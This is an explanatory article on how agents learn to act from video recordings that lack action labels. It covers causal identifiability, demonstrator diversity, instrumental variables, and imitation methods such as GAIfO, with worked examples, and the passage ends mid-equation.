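# Learning What Actions Do by Watching, When the Actions Are Not Recorded

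## What is missing when an agent learns by watching

Learning from observation is a problem in machine learning and robotics in which a program, called an agent, has to learn how to act from recordings of a demonstrator. The agent might control a robot arm, a car, or a computer's mouse and keyboard. The demonstrator may be a person, an animal or another machine. The recordings are usually plain video. They show what changed from one moment to the next but have no action labels, which would identify the action the demonstrator took at each moment. Researchers call such recordings action-free.

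The idea predates online video. *Testing Identifiability of Causal Effects* (2013), which David Galles and Judea Pearl first presented in 1995, described its main use in AI as helping an agent learn to act by passively watching other agents, including those whose choices depend on things the learner cannot see. By the time Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2019) reviewed the field in *Recent Advances in Imitation Learning from Observation*, it was called imitation from observation. It also had a practical motive, because methods that needed action labels could not use the many online videos of people doing things. The review pointed out that people often learn this way, with no explicit knowledge of the muscle commands behind what they watch.

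### A video of someone opening a jar

A twenty-second video of a person opening a jar of jam shows one hand holding the glass while the other turns the lid until it comes off. Any viewer can tell what happened, but a robot that had to repeat it would still lack most of what it needs to move its own arms.

The motor commands are the obvious gap. The camera recorded only the visible side of the motion that the muscles produced, flattened into two dimensions. Footage of people "doesn't tell you the actual detailed motions that the humans are performing", the roboticist Ken Goldberg said in an interview that Scientific American quoted. Force is also missing, since a light grip and a crushing one can look the same on screen, and no frame shows how much effort it took to break a seal. *Towards Generalist Robot Learning from Internet Video* (McCarthy, Tan and colleagues, 2024) lists touch, force,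 depth and proprioception (the body's sense of its own position) among the things that internet video does not supply. Some builders of robot datasets now add touch sensors because, as *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026) explains, images alone do not reliably reveal contact, pressure or the first moment of a slip.

Video also comes with no statement of the person's goal, no score for how well they did and no marker for where the task ends. A person opening a jam jar might want to eat the jam, check whether it has gone mouldy or empty the jar to hold paintbrushes. A learner that copies the clip cannot tell whether the task was complete once the lid was loose or only once the jam was on toast.

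The person also acted on information that the camera did not record. They may have opened the same jar yesterday, or felt the lid stick and changed their grip. In *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) treat it as normal that a watching agent does not know what other agents can perceive, what they want or what rule they follow.

Even the changes that are visible in a video aren't labeled by cause. If a cloud passes while a person opens a jar, the kitchen darkens and the jar opens in the same few frames, and nothing in the pixels shows which change the person caused.

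### States, actions and demonstrations

The standard terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. The state, s, is the full condition of the world at one moment, including where the hands and the jar are and how tight the lid is. An observation, o, is the part of the state that the learner receives. Here it is a single video frame, which doesn't show how tight the lid is. An action, a, is what the agent does at that moment, such as the turning force a robot applies at each joint.

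A policy, π(a | s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s. The person in the kitchen has one, even if they couldn't write it down. The transition distribution, p(s′ | s, a), gives the probability of each next state s′ after the agent takes action a in state s. The reward, r(s, a), scores action a in state s with a number, and a reinforcement learner tries to collect as much reward as it can over time.

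A demonstration with action labels is a sequence of states and actions: s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on. Without the actions, only the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on remain, or a series of frames if the demonstration is a video. Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues (2025) give an example of a labelled demonstration in *Learning from Observation*. A teacher guides a robot's arm through a task by hand while the robot records its joint angles, which are part of the state, and its joint torques, which are the actions. A camera would capture the angles at best, and not the torques.

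McCarthy and colleagues argue that annotators generally cannot label internet video with robot actions afterwards, because a particular robot's low-level actions do not match the unrestricted range of actions in the videos. For example, a person opening a jar never issued commands to a seven-jointed arm, so there are no such commands to record. An annotator can write "turned the lid", but somebody still has to translate that into torques.

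The missing column rules out the simplest way of learning from a demonstrator. Behavioural cloning trains a policy by supervised learning, the method of fitting a model to examples with known answers. The state is the input and the demonstrator's action is the answer. Training adjusts the policy to make this quantity small:

average of −log π(a | s) over all recorded pairs (s, a)

If the policy gives the recorded action a probability of 0.5, that pair contributes about 0.69 to the loss; at 0.9 it contributes about 0.11. Training therefore pushes probability towards whatever the demonstrator did. Without action labels, none of these terms can be computed, however much video there is, because each one requires the specific action the demonstrator took.

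The formula also omits the next state, s′, and labelling the actions does not fix this. A cloned policy can match the demonstrator's choices closely without containing any information about their effects. One result, described by Burnwal and colleagues, is that when the policy makes an error and drifts into a state the demonstrations never covered, it has no sound basis for its next action, and its behaviour moves further from the demonstrator's.

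### Seeing and doing

What an action brings about is its causal effect. The usual notation comes from Pearl. Lattimore and Ong (2018), in *A Primer on Causal Analysis*, define do(X = x) as an intervention that sets a variable X to the value x. For an agent, then, the causal effect of an action is

p(s′ | s, do(a))

the distribution of the next state when something outside the situation sets the action to a, whatever would usually have determined it. An observer collects a different quantity: how often s′ followed on those occasions when the demonstrator chose a in state s. If s contained everything that influenced both the choice and the outcome, the two would be equal. A watching agent can seldom count on that.

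The philosopher James Woodward (2007) uses the example of a barometer. Atmospheric pressure drives both the barometer's reading and the arrival of a storm, so someone who sees the needle drop has good reason to expect a storm. Pushing the needle down with a finger produces the same reading but doesn't change the weather, so that reading gives no reason to expect one.

The mistake can have serious consequences when it involves actions. Bareinboim and colleagues use the example of a clinic that offers two treatments, A and B.

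Patients' ages are spread evenly on a scale from 0 to 1, and the observer cannot see them. Doctors give A to everyone at 0.8 or above and B to everyone else. Patients below 0.4 recover under A, and the cut-off under B is lower, say 0.2.

| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery among the patients who got it from their doctors | 0% | 25% |
| Recovery if every patient got it | 40% | 20% |

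Treatment B looks better in the top row, which shows what an observer sees, but A is better by two to one in the bottom row, which shows what giving each treatment would produce. A looks useless to the observer only because doctors reserve it for patients too old to recover under either treatment. Random assignment would reveal this, because a patient's age would no longer affect which treatment they get.

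Video without action labels is harder to learn from than these clinic records, which list the treatment each patient received. Without that column, an observer would know only that 20% of patients recovered overall. An agent learning from action-free recordings is in roughly the same position. In *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity*, Schur (2026) proves that such data from a single demonstrator are generally not enough to determine the effects of actions.

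### Two models and three questions

Research in this field often uses two kinds of learned model. The first, a forward dynamics model, takes an observation and an action and predicts the next observation. A large one is often called a world model. Given a closed jar and a quarter turn to the left, it should predict a looser lid.

An inverse dynamics model takes two successive observations and infers the action between them. For example, given observations of a lid before and after a quarter turn, it should return the quarter turn.

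Inverse models and forward dynamics models do different tasks, and a model can be good at one without being good at the other. An inverse model could identify every time someone turns a lid in a video collection, yet be unable to predict what turning a childproof cap would do. Continuing videos convincingly does not make a model a forward dynamics model in this sense either. Kim (2026) notes in *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints* that a model trained only on observed transitions can learn which events go together without learning what would happen under a different action.

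Suppose now that the person in the kitchen holds the jar under the hot tap before turning the lid. An agent watching this faces three questions:

- Which action did the demonstrator take?
- Why did the demonstrator take it?
- What would the action do if the learner took it?

In everyday speech, we often describe an action, the reason for it and its effect together ("she ran it under hot water to loosen it"), but the evidence for each is different. The change on screen helps identify the action, though it is better evidence that she used the tap than of how hard she gripped. The reason depends on what she wanted and knew, in this case that the lid was stuck. The effect depends on how lids respond to heat and on the learner's own body. Burnwal and colleagues give the example of a robot with a low speed limit that cannot reproduce a fast robot's behaviour even when it has every action label.

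An agent can know which action was taken and still be badly wrong about its effect. The clinic's records show exactly which treatment each patient received, but they are still misleading about which treatment works. In the kitchen, if people use hot water only on stubborn jars, those jars may take longer to open than the rest. An agent that knew when people used hot water but ignored why could conclude that it makes jars harder to open.

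### Why learn from video at all

Learning by watching is attractive because it can draw on much more data. Ye and colleagues place data from real robots at the top of a pyramid, as the most directly usable kind and the most expensive, since every hour requires hardware, an operator and someone to reset the scene. The largest robot dataset for which they list a duration, from 2026, has about 3,600 hours, and one from 2015 already had 700. They pooled six families of datasets, some of them simulated, to get a little over 10,000 hours.

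Video collections are larger than that. *From Human Videos to Robot Manipulation* (2026) describes a single collection of 100,000 hours of factory footage, largely without annotations. Goldberg's *How to Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* sets a much higher target of around 100,000 years, which is the amount of data behind today's large vision-language models, converted into time.

Computer control has the same imbalance. Standard Intelligence's *The First Fully General Computer Action Model* (February 2026) reports 11 million hours of screen recordings, compared with 40,000 hours that contractors had labelled with key presses and mouse movements, or 275 hours of video for each labelled hour. It also puts the largest open dataset of computer actions at under 20 hours. That looks too low if games count, since open-world-agents' *Generalist-IDM-1B* trained on 267 hours of gameplay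 with synchronised keyboard and mouse input.

McCarthy and colleagues argue that videos contain information a robot can use. Suppose a robot's own data cover grasping, lifting and turning, but no robot has ever made jam. Videos of people making jam show the order of the steps and what each intermediate result looks like, and the robot's data provide the movements. The argument assumes that the robot's body can do roughly what a human body can. It also assumes that people film the task, which McCarthy and colleagues concede is doubtful for some factory work.

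*Ego4WAM* (2026), a study of robot models that learn from first-person video of people, also provides some direct evidence. Labelling the actions in such video requires reconstructing the hands and tracking the camera, and failures at either step reduce the usable data. About 12,000 hours had labels good enough for training on actions. Pretraining on video without human action labels still improved the robot's later performance. The robot then had to learn from labelled data, including its own, which commands would produce the changes it had watched.

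## What recordings without actions can and cannot determine

With enough video of one demonstrator, a learner can estimate p(o′ | o), the probability of each next observation given the current one. Many combinations of the demonstrator's choices and the actions' effects produce the same probabilities, so the probabilities alone don't determine what any action does. Schur illustrates this with a video of a television whose channel changes from time to time. Someone off camera may be using a remote control, or the television may be faulty.

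### One viewer and a television

Suppose the channel changes in 30% of minutes (the figures for this example are invented). At least three explanations fit.

| Explanation | Share of minutes with a press | Chance of a change with a press | Chance of a change without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty set: it switches itself and ignores the remote | any | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Perfect remote: every press works | 30% | 1 | 0 |
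| Unreliable remote: half of all presses work | 60% | 0.5 | 0 |

Schur assumes that nothing hidden influences both the viewer's choice and the set, so the probability of a change when the viewer presses the button equals the probability under do(press), where the learner presses it. That probability could be 0.3, 0.5 or 1, and with the faulty set the press makes no difference. Another thousand hours of video would only make the 30% estimate more precise.

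Write q for the share of minutes with a press, u for the chance of a change with a press and v for the chance without one. The video supplies a single equation:

0.3 = q·u + (1 − q)·v

It has three unknowns. With any number of actions and outcomes, the equation becomes

p(o′ | o) = Σₐ p(o′ | o, a) π(a | o)

where the sum runs over the possible actions. The learner can estimate the left side and wants both factors on the right. Schur proves that in general many pairs of factors give the same sum, even if the learner knows how many actions there are. The proof uses a state with two equally likely successors and a demonstrator who picks each of two actions half the time. Each action might lead to its own successor with certainty, or might merely favour it by three to one. The recordings look the same either way.

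A learner can resolve the ambiguity by assuming more. If it assumed that every action had a fully predictable result, for example, only the perfect remote would fit. But that answer would come from the assumption, and it would be wrong if the television sometimes switched by itself. *On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies* (2025) proves, under its own assumptions, that one way of training on video recovers suitable codes for the actions. Schur looks for the missing information in the differences between demonstrators.

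### A second viewer

Suppose each recording is labeled with who was watching. If the channel changes equally often for everybody, the television itself is probably causing the changes. If it changes more often for some viewers than for others, and viewers can affect the television only through the remote, the difference must come from how they use the remote.

Each demonstrator e now has a separate equation:

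p(o′ | o, e) = Σₐ p(o′ | o, a) πₑ(a | o)

Demonstrators can have different policies πₑ, but the effect p(o′ | o, a) is the same for all of them. Schur calls this the exclusion restriction, meaning that given the observation and the action, the demonstrator's identity does not affect what happens next. For example, Bob may press more often than Ann, but their presses have the same effect.

Say the channel changes in 20% of Ann's minutes and 70% of Bob's. Subtracting Ann's equation from Bob's gives

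0.5 = (q_Bob − q_Ann)(u − v)

The two press rates can differ by at most 1, so the chances of a change with and without a press must differ by at least 0.5. That already rules out a faulty set that ignores the remote. It doesn't settle how good the remote is, because there are two equations and now four unknowns. All of these fit:

| Chance of a change with a press | Chance without one | Ann presses | Bob presses |
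|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.2 | never | every minute |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 12.5% of minutes | 75% of minutes |
| 1 | 0 | 20% of minutes | 70% of minutes |

Schur chooses among such solutions with a minimum-volume rule, which picks the action effects that differ from one another as little as the data allow. Here it picks the top row. Schur calls the rule conservative because it attributes no more influence to actions than the differences between demonstrators require.

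### How different the demonstrators must be

The rule comes from remote sensing. A pixel in a satellite image may cover some grass, some water and some bare soil, so its colour is a blend of three pure colours that may not appear anywhere in the image. If the pixels are varied enough, they can be plotted as points, and the corners of the smallest triangle containing them all are the pure colours. *On Identifiability of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Fu, Huang and Sidiropoulos, 2017) traces the idea to a conjecture from the 1990s that researchers have since proved, and extends it to a wider class of blends.

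For a learner watching demonstrators, each demonstrator corresponds to a pixel and each action's effect to a pure colour. Demonstrators are "varied enough" when their policies meet the sufficiently scattered condition. Suppose the demonstrators are viewers with three actions: channel up, channel down and leave it alone. Each viewer's policy can be plotted as a point in a triangle with one action at each corner. A viewer who always goes up sits on the "up" corner, and one who mixes all three equally sits in the middle. A rubber band stretched around all the points must enclose the largest circle that fits inside the triangle, and must touch that circle only where the circle touches the triangle's sides.

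The rule can recover all three effects exactly even if no viewer takes the same action all the time. For example, there could be six viewers, one for each ordered pair of actions, who each take the first action in their pair 75% of the time and the second 25% of the time. Their band encloses the circle, so recovery is exact. If they split their time 60 to 40 instead, the band cuts across the circle and exact recovery is no longer guaranteed. The threshold for this arrangement is a two-thirds share for the first action.

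In matrix form, the equations for one state are P = TΠ. Each column of P is one demonstrator's distribution over next states, each column of T is one action's effect, and each column of Π is one demonstrator's policy. The rule is to

minimise det(TᵀT), subject to P = TΠ

with every column a probability distribution. The determinant is the squared volume that the action effects span. For the television it equals (u − v)², which is 0.25 in the top row of Ann and Bob's table and 1 in the bottom row.

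Two actions are the hardest case. The triangle shrinks to a line with "press" at one end and "don't press" at the other, and the largest "circle" that fits inside is the whole line. *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition* (Barbarino, Gillis and Saha, 2025) states the general result that, with two factors, "sufficiently scattered" means each factor appears somewhere in pure form. Here, that requires one viewer who presses every minute and another who never presses. Suppose Ann presses in 20% of minutes and Bob in 70%, with a perfect remote. The rule picks the mildest effects that fit, so it gives 0.7 for pressing and 0.2 for not pressing, when the true values are 1 and 0.

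The learner can't tell from the recordings that this has happened, because the condition concerns the demonstrators' policies, which the video doesn't record. A third viewer whose channel changes in 40% of minutes wouldn't help, since that rate lies between Ann's and Bob's. A viewer whose channel changes in 95% of minutes would raise the estimate for a press from 0.7 to 0.95.

More actions relax the requirement for pure behaviour but don't remove it. Barbarino and colleagues' count implies that, with k actions, each action needs at least k − 1 demonstrators who never take it, and Schur's theorem requires this in every state. People seldom avoid an action so completely. Schur also requires a finite, known number of actions, which suits a remote control better than a robot arm with continuous torques.

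A learner has to estimate each demonstrator's rates from a limited recording, so the estimates are noisy. Barbarino and colleagues note that with the basic condition alone, even tiny errors in the data can move the minimum-volume answer far from the truth. They prove that the error stays bounded if the demonstrators are spread widely enough for the rubber band to enclose a larger circle, clipped at the triangle's edges. This guarantee holds only for noise below a limit, which falls to zero as the larger circle shrinks to the original one. Schur proposes a way to train neural networks on the same principle, but the paper reports no experiments, so it is still unknown how much of this matters in practice.

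### Which action is which

Even a learner that perfectly recovers what each action does and how often Bob takes it cannot determine which name belongs to which action. It might find that "action 1" always changes the channel, "action 2" never does, and Bob takes action 1 in 70% of minutes. Swapping the two names throughout would fit the video equally well. With three actions, all six ways of assigning the names would fit equally well.

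The rule also works on one state at a time, so the names could differ between states. Action 1 might mean "up" on channel 4 and "down" on channel 5. Schur shows that this can't happen if an action's effect changes smoothly as the state changes, the learner can get from any state to any other without a jump, and no two actions ever have the same effect. Under these conditions, swapping names between states would make the effect attached to a name change suddenly. The names must therefore be the same in every state, and a few labelled examples are enough to determine them.

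This argument works for a volume dial because its positions are continuous, but television channels are separate. On a television with 50 channels and two actions, the actions can be named in two ways on each channel, independently of the other channels. That makes 2⁵⁰ combinations, so the learner needs a label on every channel.

Some actions can't be told apart, whatever their labels. At full volume, for example, pressing "louder" has the same effect as pressing nothing. Pressing a shuffle button that goes up or down with equal probability looks the same as choosing between the up and down buttons at random. Schur treats such cases as a limit of the data rather than a weakness of the method, and the remaining states can still be recoverable.

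### The comparison with instrumental variables

Schur compares demonstrator identity to an instrumental variable, a tool economists use when they can't run an experiment. *Instrumental Variables in Causal Inference and Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, defines an instrument as something that changes the treatment but has no direct effect on the outcome. *Causal inference via implied interventions* (2025) retells a standard example about schooling and pay. Able people may stay in school longer and would earn more anyway, so simply comparing the pay of people with more and less schooling can mislead. Living near a college also leads people to stay in school longer, but plausibly has nothing to do with their ability. If people who grew up near a college earn more, the extra schooling is the likely reason.

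In the simplest version, the effect of the treatment is the difference in outcomes divided by the difference in treatment. For Ann and Bob, the difference in outcomes is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. If a log from the remote showed that Ann pressed in 20% of minutes and Bob in 70%, the difference in treatment would also be 0.5, and the effect of a press would be 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 1. With action-free video, the learner knows only that the difference in treatment can't exceed 1, so the effect must be at least 0.5.

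Unlike Schur's model, an instrument can deal with a hidden confounder, such as ability, because the instrument is unrelated to it. Schur's model excludes confounders by assuming that each demonstrator's choice depends only on the current observation and on who they are. Both methods share a weakness, though. The survey warns that nobody can test whether an instrument affects the outcome by some other route, and the exclusion restriction in Schur's model is the same kind of assumption.

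Statisticians have also studied treatments that nobody recorded. *Causal Inference with a Hidden Treatment* (Zhou and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2024) uses two imperfect signals in place of the missing record. For example, a researcher studying masks who can't see who wore one might ask people whether they did and check who had recently bought some. If the self-report, the purchase and the health outcome are related only through actual mask-wearing, after accounting for recorded background factors, then the pattern of agreement among the three determines the effect, except that it doesn't show which of the two groups wore masks. Knowing that self-reports are more accurate than random guessing then identifies that group.

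This suggests a way to avoid needing one viewer who always presses the button and another who never does. The two signals could be a microphone that sometimes picks up the click of the remote and a camera that sometimes records a raised arm, provided their errors were unrelated. The method still assumes that no unmeasured factor influences both the treatment and the outcome.

### Finding what the demonstrators control

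A learner may not even know which part of the picture the demonstrator controls. *Towards Principled Representation Learning from Videos for Reinforcement Learning* (Misra, Saran and colleagues, 2024) describes a screen of identical mazes, each with its own moving figure, only one of which the agent controls. Without action labels, the learner can't tell which maze the agent controls, so it has to remember the state of all of them, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of mazes. Recordings with actions would be enough to learn a compact description of the state that supports good control, but the paper proves that in such cases no amount of video alone is enough.

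*Offline Action-Free Learning of Ex-BMDPs by Comparing Diverse Datasets* (Levine, Stone and Zhang, 2025) gets around this result by using recordings from two agents that behave differently. Only the figure that the agents control will move differently between the two sets of recordings.

The CRAFT algorithm trains a model to estimate, from two successive observations, the odds that they came from one agent rather than the other. With equal amounts of video from Ann and Bob, a minute with a channel change is 3.5 times as likely to be Bob's as Ann's, and a minute without one is about 2.7 times as likely to be Ann's as Bob's. Rain outside the window doesn't alter those odds, because it falls equally often in both sets of recordings. The model therefore gives similar estimates for pairs of observations that involve the same controlled change, however different their backgrounds look.

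Two different changes can have the same value by coincidence, so CRAFT works forward from a starting state that all the recordings share. From that state, each possible next state has its own value, so the algorithm can sort the recordings into groups by value. It merges groups whose observations a classifier can't tell apart, then repeats the process for the next step. Levine and colleagues prove that the amount of data required doesn't depend directly on how complicated the background is.

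CRAFT was tested on a small artificial problem with 128 on-off features. The agents directly controlled only one of these, a switch. One agent set the switch at random, and the other left it alone three-quarters of the time. With 500 recordings from each agent, CRAFT read the switch correctly 86.4% of the time. Accuracy rose to 97.7% with 1,000 recordings per agent and to above 99.9% with 5,000.

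A simpler method picked the features that best revealed which agent was acting. It started level with CRAFT, at 87.4%, but fell to 82.1% with the most data. One decoy feature was a copy of the switch that was inverted in half the recordings. This copy showed whether the switch had moved, which distinguished the agents, but not which way it pointed.

CRAFT recovers the state that the agents control, whereas Schur's method aims to recover the actions and their effects. CRAFT also relies on strong assumptions: actions must have fully predictable results, every recording must start from the same controlled state, and the two agents must behave differently in every state. A television that sometimes switches by itself violates the first assumption.

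The agents must also ignore the background. If Bob changes channel whenever it rains, the learned state may include the rain. Levine and colleagues suggest that this could be useful, since a feature that skilled agents respond to may matter for the task. That is a fair point if the aim is to do what Bob does, but including the rain is an error if the aim is to learn what the remote controls.

### When demonstrators differ in more than their choices

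Schur's argument depends mostly on the exclusion restriction, which real demonstrators could easily violate. Suppose Ann and Bob own different television sets and neither ever touches a remote. Ann's set changes channel by itself in 20% of minutes, and Bob's older one does so in 70%. Anyone applying the minimum-volume rule to these recordings would infer that Bob takes an action every minute that raises the chance of a channel change from 0.2 to 0.7, even though neither of them took any action.

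Differences in tools and bodies cause the same problem less obviously. Ann and Bob might both press in 70% of minutes, but all of Bob's presses work and only two in seven of Ann's do, because her batteries are low. When people open jars, one might have a stronger grip and another a rubber mat. The method needs demonstrators who make very different choices. The easiest way to find them is to collect video from many people in many places, but those people will also have different kitchens, hands and equipment.

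One remedy is to treat the equipment as part of the observation and compare only viewers who own the same model of set. This makes the restriction more believable, but the learner then needs enough variety among the owners of each model, and the relevant difference in equipment has to be visible, which low batteries are not. Recordings in which Ann and Bob swap living rooms would be better evidence. If the high rate of changes follows Bob, his behaviour is the likely cause, but if it stays with the set, the cause is more likely to be the set.

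Another approach defines an action by its result, so different bodies can perform the same action with different commands. Wang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Imitation from Heterogeneous Demonstrations using Grounded Latent-Action World Models*, trained a system called GLAM on demonstrations from a robot arm and a free-floating gripper in simulation. GLAM learns to give two movements the same code if they have the same effect on the surroundings, whichever body made them. For each task, it had 100 arm demonstrations with action labels and 400 gripper demonstrations without them.

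The hardest task was stacking three cubes with two arms in simulation. The version of GLAM that tracked only the outline of the objects succeeded 72.7% of the time, while no earlier method that Wang and colleagues tested exceeded 4%. Part of the gap reflects GLAM's extra data, since some of the earlier methods could use only the 100 labelled demonstrations, but one that learned from the extra data as well also failed to exceed 4%.

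These results show that demonstrators don't need identical bodies if the learner has some labelled data from its own body. They are weaker evidence about differences in surroundings, because the gripper's recordings used the same camera position, tabletop, objects and tasks as the robot's. Wang and colleagues had not tried video from the web, where all of these vary together. Matching movements by their effects also assumes that the demonstrator caused those effects. A cube that slid because someone bumped the table would receive the same code as one that the gripper pushed.

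## Imitation from observation and why it copies the demonstrator

Schur's result applies to a learner that only watches. A learner with its own body, real or simulated, can also try an action and see what happens. Methods of imitation from observation usually combine the two. The learner practices to find out which commands produce the same changes that the demonstrator produced in the recordings, so a learner that fully succeeds also reproduces the demonstrator's mistakes.

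### How GAIfO works

Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2019), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation*, wanted the learner's actions to have the same effect on the environment as the demonstrator's, even if the actions differed. Their method, GAIfO, needs recordings of the demonstrator's states and an environment in which the learner can practise. It trains two neural networks, a policy and a discriminator. The policy picks the learner's actions. The discriminator takes a state s and the state s′ that followed it, and outputs a number D(s, s′) between 0 and 1.

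Training repeats four steps:

1. The learner acts in its own environment and stores the pairs it produces.
2. Training adjusts the discriminator so that its output is closer to 1 for the learner's pairs and closer to 0 for the demonstrator's.
3. Each step the learner took earns a reward of −log D(s, s′). The reward is high when the output is low, which happens when the step resembles one of the demonstrator's.
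4. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to earn more of this reward.

The cycle continues until the policy stops improving. Both networks work on the same quantity, which the discriminator's training pushes up and the policy's training pushes down:

average of log D(s, s′) over the learner's pairs + average of log(1 − D(s, s′)) over the demonstrator's pairs

The formula does not include the demonstrator's actions. If the two sets of pairs have nothing in common, a good discriminator brings the formula's value up to 0. If the sets match exactly, the best discriminator outputs 0.5 for every pair and the value is 2 log 0.5, or about −1.39, which is the lowest any policy can reach against the best discriminator.

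Pairs of states matter because a single state doesn't show direction. The review of the field by Torabi and colleagues gives the example of two agents moving round a ring at the same speed, one clockwise and one anticlockwise. Both visit every point equally often, so a discriminator that saw one state at a time couldn't tell them apart. *Imitation Learning from Observations by Minimizing Inverse Dynamics Disagreement* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2019) compared pairs with single states on six simulated control tasks. Pairs gave higher average scores on four tasks and about the same scores on the other two.

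### Rewarding similarity directly

Some methods use a hand-designed reward instead of a discriminator. Time-contrastive networks (TCN), for example, turn each video frame into a list of numbers, called features, so that frames close together in time get similar features. The learner then earns more reward the closer its features are to the demonstrator's at the same time step. Another method predicts the demonstrator's next state and rewards the learner for reaching a state close to it.

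A reward tied to the time step requires the learner to keep pace with the recording. Someone who opens a jar correctly but starts three seconds late would score badly. Closeness to the recording can also be a poor guide to what matters in a task. Burnwal and colleagues describe a robot that should pick up a pen and put it in a box. If most of the reward comes late in the task, the robot can collect some of it by moving its empty hand to the box.

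### What the experiments found

The original GAIfO experiments used simulated physics tasks, including balancing a two-part pendulum, hopping on one leg and walking on two. The demonstrators were agents that had already learned each task from its real reward. When the learner received a short list of numbers describing the state, GAIfO did about as well as GAIL. GAIL, an earlier method by Ho and Ermon, works the same way but compares states and actions, so it needs action labels.

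TCN did poorly on all the tasks that Torabi and colleagues discuss. They suggest that it struggled with hopping and walking because the same states recur, which a time-dependent reward handles badly. Behavioural cloning from observation (BCO), which infers the missing actions and then copies them, did well at balancing but poorly at hopping and walking.

Learning from images was harder. GAIfO beat BCO and TCN but fell short of the demonstrator. It matched a reinforcement learner that received the real reward and the same kind of images, so the shortfall probably came from state information missing from the images.

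In their 2025 survey, Burnwal and colleagues place GAIfO in a large family of "distribution matching" methods, which aim to make the learner's states, or changes of state, occur as often as the demonstrator's. Later methods mostly keep this aim but change the algorithm. Some reuse old practice data, which GAIfO discards after each update. One replaces the discriminator with a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, and gets a steadier reward. Others need no live practice but require action-labelled data from the learner's own body.

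Desai, Karnan and colleagues (2020) applied the same idea outside imitation. In *An Imitation from Observation Approach to Transfer Learning with Dynamics Mismatch*, they used a GAIfO-like discriminator to make a simulator behave more like the environment it stood in for. Recent work also builds on BCO, including *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback* (2026).

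### The copying argument

The case for expecting these methods to copy has four parts:

1. Without a reward, the demonstrator's behaviour is the only standard of success.
2. Without action labels, that standard covers only changes of state.
3. The training objective is lowest when the learner's changes match the demonstrator's.
4. The demonstrator's changes include the results of mistakes and needless steps, so a learner that reaches the lowest value reproduces those too.

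A small grid shows how this happens. The agent starts at A, has to reach E, and moves one square at a time.

| | F | G | H | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | C | D | E |

The short route, A–B–C–D–E, takes four moves. The demonstrator always goes A–B–F–G–H–D–E, which takes six, for no good reason. Suppose the learner has found the short route and always takes it. For each move, the best possible discriminator outputs the learner's share divided by the sum of both agents' shares, so the rewards are as follows.

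| Moves | Share of learner's moves (each) | Share of demonstrator's moves (each) | D | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A→B, D→E | 1/4 | 1/6 | 0.6 | 0.51 |
| B→C, C→D | 1/4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B→F, F→G, G→H, H→D | 0 | 1/6 | 0 | very large, if the learner tries them |

The two moves that make the route short earn no reward, while any step onto the detour earns a large reward. The objective is −0.56 for the short route and −1.39 for the detour, and training the policy lowers the objective, so it favors the detour. If each move used a unit of battery, the learner would use six units instead of four, but the objective doesn't include battery use.

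Suppose the demonstrator also wastes a turn at G by walking into the wall above it. The recording contains the pair G→G, so the learner will waste a turn there too. It might walk into the wall or wait, because both produce the same pair. If hitting the wall damages the robot, the learner can't learn that from the recording. Kidambi, Chang and Sun (2021) make the general point in *MobILE* that, without further assumptions, a learner that sees only states can't learn to minimise a cost function that depends on the action.

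With action labels, the learner could tell whether the demonstrator hit the wall, but it could still take the detour. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) points out that an agent trained by imitation with labels never sees what happens when it acts differently from the demonstrator.

Copying is sometimes the right choice. The demonstrator may have avoided C because the floor there was wet, and a learner that copies the detour avoids the wet floor too, without knowing why. But a learner that can't see the demonstrator's reasons can also respond to the wrong cue, a problem known as causal confusion.

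Published results provide less evidence about copying than one might expect. Burnwal and colleagues complain that most studies judge an imitator by its total reward, and two agents can earn the same total while behaving differently. On the grid, both routes would get the same score for reaching E. The argument therefore rests mainly on the mathematics of the objective.

### What action labels would add

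Yang and colleagues worked out exactly how much is lost when the labels are missing. Their result uses the KL divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another, which is zero only when the two are the same. Write ρ_L for how often things happen when the learner acts and ρ_D for how often they happen when the demonstrator acts. If both agents act in an environment with the same dynamics, then

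KL[ρ_L(a | s, s′) ‖ ρ_D(a | s, s′)] = KL[ρ_L(s, a) ‖ ρ_D(s, a)] − KL[ρ_L(s, s′) ‖ ρ_D(s, s′)]

Imitation with labels, as in GAIL, makes the first term on the right small, while imitation without labels, as in GAIfO, makes the second one small. (Both methods use a divergence closely related to KL instead of KL itself, and Yang and colleagues extend their analysis to cover it.) The left-hand side, the inverse dynamics disagreement, measures how differently the two agents choose among actions that produce the same change.

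The proof splits the triple (s, a, s′) in two ways. The first takes the state and action, then the next state. The next state follows the same transition distribution for both agents, so it adds nothing to the divergence, and the divergence between the triples equals the divergence between the state–action pairs. The second takes the change (s, s′), then the action behind it, so the divergence between the triples equals the divergence between the changes plus the disagreement about the actions behind them. Setting the two results equal gives the formula.

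For example, suppose both agents take the detour on the grid and can make any move by walking or jumping. The demonstrator walks 90% of the time and the learner walks half the time. Their changes of state are identical, so GAIfO's objective is already at its minimum. But their state–action pairs have a divergence of 0.51, all of which is inverse dynamics disagreement.

The disagreement disappears when only one action can produce each change, or when the two agents mix equivalent actions in the same proportions. Yang and colleagues tested this on a grid by varying the number of interchangeable actions. GAIL and GAIfO earned the same reward when each move had only one action, and GAIfO fell further behind GAIL as the number of alternatives grew.

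How often real robots have such alternatives is disputed. Yang and colleagues give the example of a robotic hand with more joints than it needs, where countless combinations of forces produce the same change of pose. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *On the Guaranteed Almost Equivalence between Imitation Learning from Observation and Demonstration*, argue that for many robots the problem hardly arises. They start from the standard equation of motion for a jointed robot:

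M(q)q̈ + C(q, q̇)q̇ + G(q) = u

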